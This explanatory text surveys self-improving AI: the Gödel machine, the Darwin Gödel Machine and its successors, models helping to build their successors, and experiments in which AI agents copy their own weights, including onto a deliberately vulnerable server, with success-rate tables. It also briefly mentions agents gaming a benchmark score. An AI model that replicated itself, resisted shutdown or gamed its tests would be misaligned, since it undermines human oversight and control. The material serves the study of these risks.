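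Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a working system by replacing the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming problems. They also ran it once without self-modification and once without its archive of earlier versions. These runs test whether self-improvement and open-ended search contribute separately.

### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

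The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that make statements about themselves. Schmidhuber's machine is a computer with a lifetime of T steps. Its program has two parts that run side by side:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm;
- a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of the whole program and for proofs that they are worthwhile.

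The searcher builds its proofs from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the goal, the resources each action uses, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. Like a quine, the program can contain a full description of itself.

The goal takes the form of a utility function. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

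u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here s is the machine's state, including its program; Env is the environment's state; r(t) is the reward at the present step t; and E is the expected value.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It is looking for a proof of this statement:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

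The switchbit is a bit the machine sets to 1 to run the rewrite. The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time. The left side is the expected utility of switching at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility of keeping the current program and continuing to search. Once the machine has a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

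The right side prevents the machine from grabbing the first improvement it finds, because it includes any better rewrites that the present program would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. A rewrite would raise this to 2 but would erase the searcher. If the machine searched for another 100 steps, it would find a rewrite that earns 3:

- switching now is worth 1,000 × 2 = 2,000;
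- searching on is worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800.

The machine can't prove that it should switch, so it keeps searching. If the later rewrite earned only 2.1 per step, continuing to search would be worth 1,990, and switching now would be better.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows more generally that any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The theorem also addresses a problem with other self-improving systems. If a fixed part does the improving, a designer can add a second part to improve the first, but then the second part is fixed. The Gödel machine needs only one level, because a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile already takes into account how that rewrite affects all later ones.

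### Optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function

A rewrite is optimal only according to the machine's utility function. Schmidhuber mentions environments that give the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, where the machine may delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one.

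The axioms matter just as much. If they describe the environment wrongly, the proofs are not guaranteed to hold in the actual environment. If they contradict one another, the machine can prove anything, so the theorem requires them to be consistent.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. It compares switching to a rewrite with what the present searcher would otherwise find, and a poor searcher may find nothing. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some useful rewrites however long it searches.

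Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. But people often adopt a change without proof, after trying it and seeing that it works. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" worked this way, keeping the self-modifications that led to faster reward and undoing the others. He considered it theoretically much weaker than the Gödel machine, because a change that has worked so far may not be the best one available.

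### Why nobody built a practical version

The first obstacle is the time needed to find a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length ℓ gets a share of about 1/K^ℓ. The search can therefore take K^ℓ times as long as running the right program straight away.

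With 32 instructions and a program 20 instructions long, that factor is 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰. Because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem, computer scientists consider the method's order of complexity optimal, but no real computer could run such a search. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its searcher by rewriting it. But it would still have to find its first proof at the original speed, and he left open which theorems a practical machine would need to be given at the start.

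The second obstacle is that the benefits of many rewrites are hard to prove. Schmidhuber gives an easy case, a rewrite that makes part of the searcher twice as fast and will clearly save more time than it takes to install. Zhang and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in the setup it was designed for but confuse the agent in another. The effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and nobody can derive it from axioms.

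Researchers tried to implement the Gödel machine in 2007 and 2012. According to Yu and colleagues, no version was feasible until capable language-model agents arrived. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several such agents inspired by the Gödel machine. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops the requirement of proof that defined the original.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

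Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had already replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

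Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the scoring rule for improvers. The system scores an improver by running it on a set of tasks and averaging the scores of its solutions.

The training task was to find a hidden pattern in noisy strings of bits. Average scores on new examples of this task rose over the first three rounds when the language model was GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Testing can identify a good change only if the model is capable enough to propose one.

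One improver that GPT-4 produced also beat the original on five tasks that were not used to develop it. The gains ranged from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 on a standard problem in logic. The strategies GPT-4 used to improve code included genetic algorithms, which simulate evolution.

Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes. STOP also follows a single line of descent from one improver to the next, with no collection of earlier versions to restart from.

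### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine does keep such a collection. It works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.

The system stores agents in an archive, which at first contains only this one. It then repeats five steps:

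1. It draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own scaffold, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming problems.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

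The last step resembles von Neumann's distinction between fertile and sterile offspring, because an agent that can't edit code can't have children. In the main run, about half of the children were fertile in this sense.

The system favours parents that score well and have few fertile children. If an agent solves a fraction α of the problems and has n fertile children, its weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

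An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. In an archive of three agents, the chances might be:

| Agent | Score | Fertile children | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 77.2% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 15.4% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 7.3% |

Agent B is as good as A but has already been drawn several times. Agent C is much worse, but the system will still draw it occasionally. Only an agent that solves every problem has no chance of being drawn.

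Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of problems. SWE-bench contains real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. Because testing is expensive, weak agents got fewer problems. On SWE-bench, every new agent tried 10 problems, and those that showed they could edit code tried 50 more. An agent tried another 140 only if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the two best in the archive.

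### Scores and transfer tests

Each run lasted 80 iterations, with one new agent per iteration. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a sample of Polyglot, scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent did equally well on the sample and the full set, so the sample was probably not easier. When the best of many agents is chosen on a small sample, part of its lead is due to luck and disappears on new problems.

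The changes that led to these scores were sensible engineering. Agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and for replacing a passage without overwriting the whole file. They began to check whether a proposed fix changed any source code, and to try again if it didn't. They also began to produce several solutions and have a language model choose the best.

OpenHands, an open-source agent that people designed, had already done about as well with the same language model, solving 51.0% of the same SWE-bench problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore caught up with good human work from a deliberately low starting point. On Polyglot, it did better than Aider, a popular agent that people had developed for over a year.

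To find out whether the improvements were general, the researchers gave the evolved scaffolds a different language model or a different benchmark:

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
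| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret all of these results as evidence of general improvement. The SWE-bench scaffold's results support this, but the Polyglot scaffold improved performance only slightly on a new benchmark and hardly at all with a new model. Many of its changes may have suited only o3-mini, the model that solved the problems during its evolution. Its improvements did carry over between programming languages. A version that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on exercises in all of them.

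There is another reason to treat the SWE-bench scores with caution. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a selection of problems that people had checked to make sure each could be solved. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had released this selection, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark as flawed.

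A score of 50.0% is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent writes code. The comparison with the first agent is more reliable, because both used the same model and faced the same faulty tests. In a separate experiment, some agents raised their score by gaming the measure instead of solving the underlying problem.

### Removing self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

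- *No self-modification.* The first agent makes every change. It edits the scaffolds of agents from the archive, so the children can become better programmers, but they never do any of the editing.
- *No archive.* Each agent edits itself, but the system keeps only the latest version that can still edit code.
- *Greedy.* Each agent edits itself, and the system always chooses the best agent so far as the parent.

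| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive contributed much more to the gains than self-modification did. With the archive and an editor that never improved, scores rose by 19 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, more than half of the full system's gain on each. Self-modification without the archive raised the SWE-bench score by 3 points and did not raise the Polyglot score. Adding self-modification to the archive raised the scores by another 11 and 10 points, respectively.

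Agents in this system could improve a great deal without modifying themselves, while self-modification alone hardly improved them. Without an archive, one bad change damages every later version, because the damaged agent has to make the next change.

Zhang and colleagues describe the version without an archive as lacking "open-ended exploration", but it also can't undo a change that makes the agent worse. The greedy version can, because it always returns to its best agent, although it never explores weaker ones. On SWE-bench, the greedy version scored about 17 points more than the version without an archive and about 10 less than the full system. Most of the archive's benefit may therefore come from keeping the best version found so far, which is ordinary engineering practice. The full system's 10-point lead over the greedy version is the evidence that weaker agents serve as stepping stones.

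The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent fits this explanation. At iterations 4 and 56, a change lowered the agent's score below its parent's, yet descendants of these weaker agents later beat all their predecessors. A greedy search would not have built on either of them. In Avida, too, harmful mutations sometimes led to later improvements.

The comparison lacks a version with neither self-modification nor an archive, which would show whether the two reinforce each other or only add up. All the versions ran for the same number of iterations, but their budgets differed. On SWE-bench, the run without self-modification and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each, while the full system's run cost more than twice that. More money might have helped the version without self-modification, although its gains had already tapered off.

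Chance is less likely to explain the differences, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's 10-point advantage over the version without self-modification is large compared with that variation.

### What counts as the self

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, "self-improvement" refers to changes in the scaffold. Everything else stays as the researchers made it:

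| Part of the system | Can an agent change it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's tools, instructions and working methods | Yes |
| The weights of the language model | No |
| The step in which o1 proposes an improvement | No |
| The archive, the choice of parents and the tests | No; these belong to the outer loop |

Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own language model, but they did not attempt this because training such models takes too much computing power. *Hyperagents* identifies the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed proposal step as a bottleneck and introduces a successor that can also edit its own improvement procedure.

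Even the part that changes is less unified than the word "self" suggests. In the Polyglot runs, the agent scored on the test problems and the agent that edited the scaffolds had the same scaffold, but the first used o3-mini and the second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The agents do not replicate themselves either. A parent writes the change that makes its child different, but the outer loop sets up the copy, scores it and decides which agents will have more children. This is Darwinian evolution in the same sense as the genetic algorithm for bus timetables, except that the agents make the changes themselves, and for a reason instead of at random.

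The term "open-ended" fits the system's search method better than its results. As in HADA, a fixed set of problems limits how far scores can rise, and 80 iterations are too few to show whether new kinds of agent would keep appearing. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the problems evolve along with the agents, and cite OMNI-EPIC as a model for doing so.

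## Whether agents that improve also get better at improving

An agent that solves more programming problems than its ancestor has improved. Its improvement is recursive only if it has also become better at producing improved versions of itself, and a programming test doesn't measure that directly. Solving problems and self-improvement overlap when an agent's job is to edit code, because it also changes itself by editing code. But an agent could raise its score by learning the quirks of one set of problems without getting better at finding faults in its own design.

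Three successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine were designed to separate the two abilities or to improve more of the process that produces new agents. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much their current models contribute to developing the next ones.

### When gains level off

Suppose that the first round of self-improvement adds g points of ability, and that each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is:

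g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total gets closer and closer to g/(1 − r) and never passes it. If r is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, but every round adds g and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. With g = 10:

| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
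| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | None |

After five rounds, the processes with r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are not far apart, and noisy test scores could easily hide the difference.

An agent can get better at improving and still have an r below 1, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. If each round makes the agent 20% better at finding improvements but leaves improvements that are 40% harder to find, r is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86, and the total levels off at 70. If the agent's skill at improving had stayed the same, r would be 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and the total would level off at 35, half as much.

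On a fixed test, scores also have to stop at 100%, whatever the value of r.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores of their own. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether such agents really have the best descendants, and built a system that chooses parents differently. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, a group made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. The system pools the test results of an agent's whole clade:

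clade score = problems solved by the agent and its descendants / problems they attempted

Suppose that two agents have two children each:

| Agent | Its own results | Its children's results | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 11 of 30, or 37% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30, or 57% |

A search based on the agents' own scores would favor A as a parent, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B. According to the Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), this credits changes that don't immediately raise an agent's own score. The choice is partly random, so lineages with few test results can still be selected.

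The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. It tests one agent on one problem at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. It therefore has about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 56 after 800. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests every new agent on a batch of problems, even if the agent fails the first nine.

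A theorem by Wang and colleagues connects this method to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. It shows that a system could make the same choices as that machine if it knew the true value of a clade, defined as the expected score of the best agent the clade will have produced by the end of the search. But the theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs uses no resources. The last assumption removes a main obstacle to building the original machine. The theorem gives a reason to estimate a lineage's future, but it doesn't show that pooled test results are a good estimate.

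For evidence, the researchers looked back at finished runs and compared each prediction with the best score any of the agent's descendants reached. They left the branch with that descendant out of the clade score, so that the score didn't include the result it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. SICA is another self-improving coding agent that relies on test scores.

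| Method of prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Task scores were poor predictors on both benchmarks. The clade score predicted better in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench figures.

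An agent's clade score predicts how good its descendants will be, which is not quite the same as how good the agent is at improving. Children inherit their parent's code, so a strong agent that makes only useless changes will still have strong children and a high clade score. A high score can therefore mean that a lineage improves quickly or that it had a good start.

The new method also produced slightly better agents. All three systems began with an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench problems. After up to 800 tests, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA, which broke down partway through. A difference of two problems could be luck. The difference in computing time was larger: the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. But part of that saving came from testing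 agents one problem at a time and running many jobs in parallel.

A longer run on all 500 problems raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tested the resulting agent on problems from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the agent it started from and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same language model. Some of the gain therefore carried over to new problems, where the agent did about as well as SWE-agent.

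In Group-Evolving Agents (2026), by Weng and colleagues, agents learn from one another by sharing experience across the population. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, scored much higher than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports the Mendel Gödel Machine's score on a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench as 78.3%. But Liu and colleagues used a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to their method.

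### Agents that can edit the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at coding can also get better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. *Hyperagents* points out that this link does not hold for tasks other than coding. Learning to write better poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the task, and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code. In the first version, which the researchers made as simple as they could, the task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the answer, and the meta agent has a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outer loop keeps an archive of agents, tests them and chooses the parents of new ones.

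On coding problems, this freedom made little difference. Scores on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, much the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine had made. The researchers then ran hyperagents on two other tasks together:

- *Paper review.* The agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- *Robot training.* The agent writes a reward function, which is a rule that gives a simulated four-legged robot points as it learns to move. During the search, the robot has to walk forwards. In the final test, it has to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

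They ran each version five times for 100 rounds. These are the median scores on the final tests, where 1 would be a perfect score for paper review:

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.000 |
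| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. The first agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The full system's lead over the human-designed reviewer, 0.71 to 0.63, is a better measure of what it achieved.

The version with an unchanging meta agent did far worse than the full system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an unchanging editor had produced more than half of the gains in coding. A likely reason is that people had given the Darwin Gödel Machine a detailed procedure for proposing changes, while the first hyperagent had only a one-sentence instruction.

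The adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine supports this explanation. People rewrote its procedure for proposing changes to suit these tasks, and the procedure then stayed fixed. The full system's lead over this version was not statistically significant. Hyperagents worked out for themselves what people would otherwise have had to design, but there is no clear evidence that they improved on the human design.

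### A direct test of the ability to improve

*Hyperagents* also measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the task. It froze a meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and recorded how much higher the best one scored on the test than the first. Because the measure subtracts the starting score, a meta agent gets no credit for beginning with a good task agent.

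For this test they chose a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, and transferred the two parts separately:

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
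| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, although it had never worked on mathematics. Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. This is good evidence that a system's ability to improve can itself improve and carry over to a new subject.

The evolved meta agents' code suggests how they got better at improving. They had begun to record which changes raised scores and to write notes for later versions. In one case, they noted that one paper reviewer was 63% accurate but rejected too many papers, while a later one was 61% accurate but more balanced, and they recommended combining the two. When a further change produced a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers, they recorded the mistake and proposed stricter criteria.

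It is less clear how much the better meta agents can achieve. The original task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so the test partly measures whether a meta agent can produce a working grader at all. In a longer experiment, where the meta agents could keep modifying themselves, the original hyperagent largely caught up with the evolved ones. After 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 64% accuracy and runs that began with the original reached 61%, which is not a significant difference.

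The evolved meta agents made the first gains larger, which means a higher g in the earlier arithmetic. The results do not show that r reached 1. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and tests were fixed. The researchers say their experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

They also let hyperagents control part of the outer loop, the rule for choosing parents. The hyperagents began with random choice and soon replaced it with rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing unexplored ones. Their average test score on the two tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule that people had written. These differences were not significant either, and they give no evidence that the agents could choose parents better than their designers did.

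### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A fixed test limits all these systems. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the test change as well as the agent. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

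The system combines hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of search. It adds evaluators, which are AI agents that judge the work of other agents, for example by reviewing code or grading proofs. They evolve in the same programs as the agents they judge:

1. For a set period, one evaluator judges all the work and does not change.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. The researchers call these examples the anchor.
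3. At a checkpoint, the rival that does best on the anchor replaces the current evaluator if it beats it.
4. The system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are not comparable with new ones. It judges an old agent's work again only when the search returns to that agent.

The checkpoints get further apart during the run to limit how much work the system has to judge again. If they come after 100, 200, 400 and 800 tests, the system has to redo at most 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 judgements over the whole run. With a checkpoint every 100 tests, the maximum would be 3,600.

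On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, this system's best agent passed 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for a version whose evaluators never changed. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%. Both benchmarks have tests that check whether code works, so here the evolving code reviewer only supplemented the test results.

Evolving evaluators made a larger difference in paper writing, which has no such tests. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the best writer under evolving evaluators and 21.8% from the best writer under a fixed evaluator, at about the same cost. But no human reviewer read the papers, and one member of the panel came from the same search as the winning writer. The AI reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 2% of the winning writer's papers and another 81%. It is hard to know whether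 the papers got better or only more convincing to AI reviewers.

The results for mathematical proofs are even weaker. One comparison at a similar stage in the search showed no advantage. A later agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a proof-writing system designed by people, but the uncertainty on each figure is about 0.4. Fewer of the agent's proofs received full marks, 48% compared with 55% for the system designed by people.

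A better evaluator does improve the search itself, since the search uses it to choose which agents will have descendants. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code shared by the programmer and the reviewer, so work on one could help the other. But these experiments compare the final agents, so unlike the test with frozen meta agents, they don't show how much of the gain came from agents that were better at making changes.

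The system also still depends on a fixed standard, because the anchor stays the same. Iacob and colleagues show that if the system compares evaluators exactly on every example in the anchor, each replacement has to get at least one more example right. An anchor of 100 equally weighted examples therefore allows at most 100 replacements. They acknowledge that the anchor limits what their evaluators can become, and that a biased anchor could push them in the wrong direction.

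They did find a way to add pressure beyond the anchor. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator run accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. In the new system, each time a reviewer was replaced, its successors got extra credit for rejecting the AI-written papers it had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates, though it agreed with the conferences' decisions less often than the lenient reviewer did. The way the pool of papers changes resembles the contest between hosts and parasites in Tierra, except that here people chose the anchor and what earned extra credit.

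### Models that help to build their successors

The language models' weights did not change in any of these systems. At AI companies, models now help develop new models, so their work can affect the weights of the next generation.

Anthropic has published self-reported figures on this for its model Claude. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads.

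These figures measure the share of the work that Claude does, and a large share need not mean a large increase in speed. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a research project's time, and choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take the other 60%. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 60% as long, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. To double the pace, AI would have to cut the total time in half.

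A rising share of the work is also weak evidence about r. The share can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't show whether each new model speeds up the development of the next by more than its predecessor did. To find out, researchers would need to compare progress across several generations and separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and computing power. Self-reported figures for a few months aren't enough, although they show that the feedback from one model to the next is no longer hypothetical.

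The process is also far from one in which a machine designs and builds its own successor. People choose the research goals, decide which model will replace the current one, and can stop the work. The company trains the successor and its engineers install the copies, so no model copies itself.

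## AI agents that copy their own weights

Since 2024, several groups have tested whether an AI agent could install a copy of itself without an engineer's help. To do this, the agent has to:

- obtain computing resources, since large models need a lot of memory and expensive processors called GPUs;
- obtain its weights, which can fill a file of more than 100 gigabytes;
- get the copy running, by installing the right software and starting both the model and its scaffold;
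- keep the copy running, although people may notice it and switch it off.

Whether an agent can obtain its weights depends on the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, so an agent that uses one may find the weights on its own machine. The weights of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stay on the company's servers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that autonomous replication may be hard to reverse and could cause anything from a minor annoyance to costly cyberattacks.

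### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that AI agents had replicated themselves. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, a Czech article about the work, gives the success rates as 50% for an agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90% for one using Qwen2.5. Each agent received a short instruction to replicate itself and had to work out which files it consisted of. One agent shut itself down when it restarted the computer to try to fix a problem.

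Critics thought the task was too easy. A commenter in the online discussion *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* described it as copying a working installation to another folder on the same computer. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* acknowledges that the agents copied their weights and scaffold and adapted to errors, but says they did not meet the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

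The Fudan group then ran a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 open-weight models ten times each. The copy had to run in a separate container, which behaves like another computer, and work without the original. An attempt succeeded if the copy's model and scaffold were both running and the agent answered a greeting.

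The researchers helped the agent a good deal by giving it a folder with its weights and code, scripts for starting the model, and permission to use the container. But they left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to find out what was missing.

Agents using 11 of the 32 models copied themselves at least once. The two best models succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 3. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

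Some of the models that failed all ten attempts may also be able to replicate. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row.

### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering the four requirements listed above. Five leading models were tested in 2025. They could rent computers, write programs that spread, and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

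The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. These scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its score is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A score of 50% therefore requires a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt. At that rate, an agent with one attempt at each of four such tasks in a row would complete all four about once in 50,000 times. Real agents can often try again, but high scores on individual tasks do not show that an agent can complete the whole sequence. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

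AISI reported that its measure of models' ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but reported no spontaneous attempts. Air, Volkov and colleagues cite these figures in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) and note that companies have given the ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a category that does not affect whether a model can be released.

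### Palisade's chain of copies

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. Their agents had to get into a server the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start them. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all attempts |
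|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

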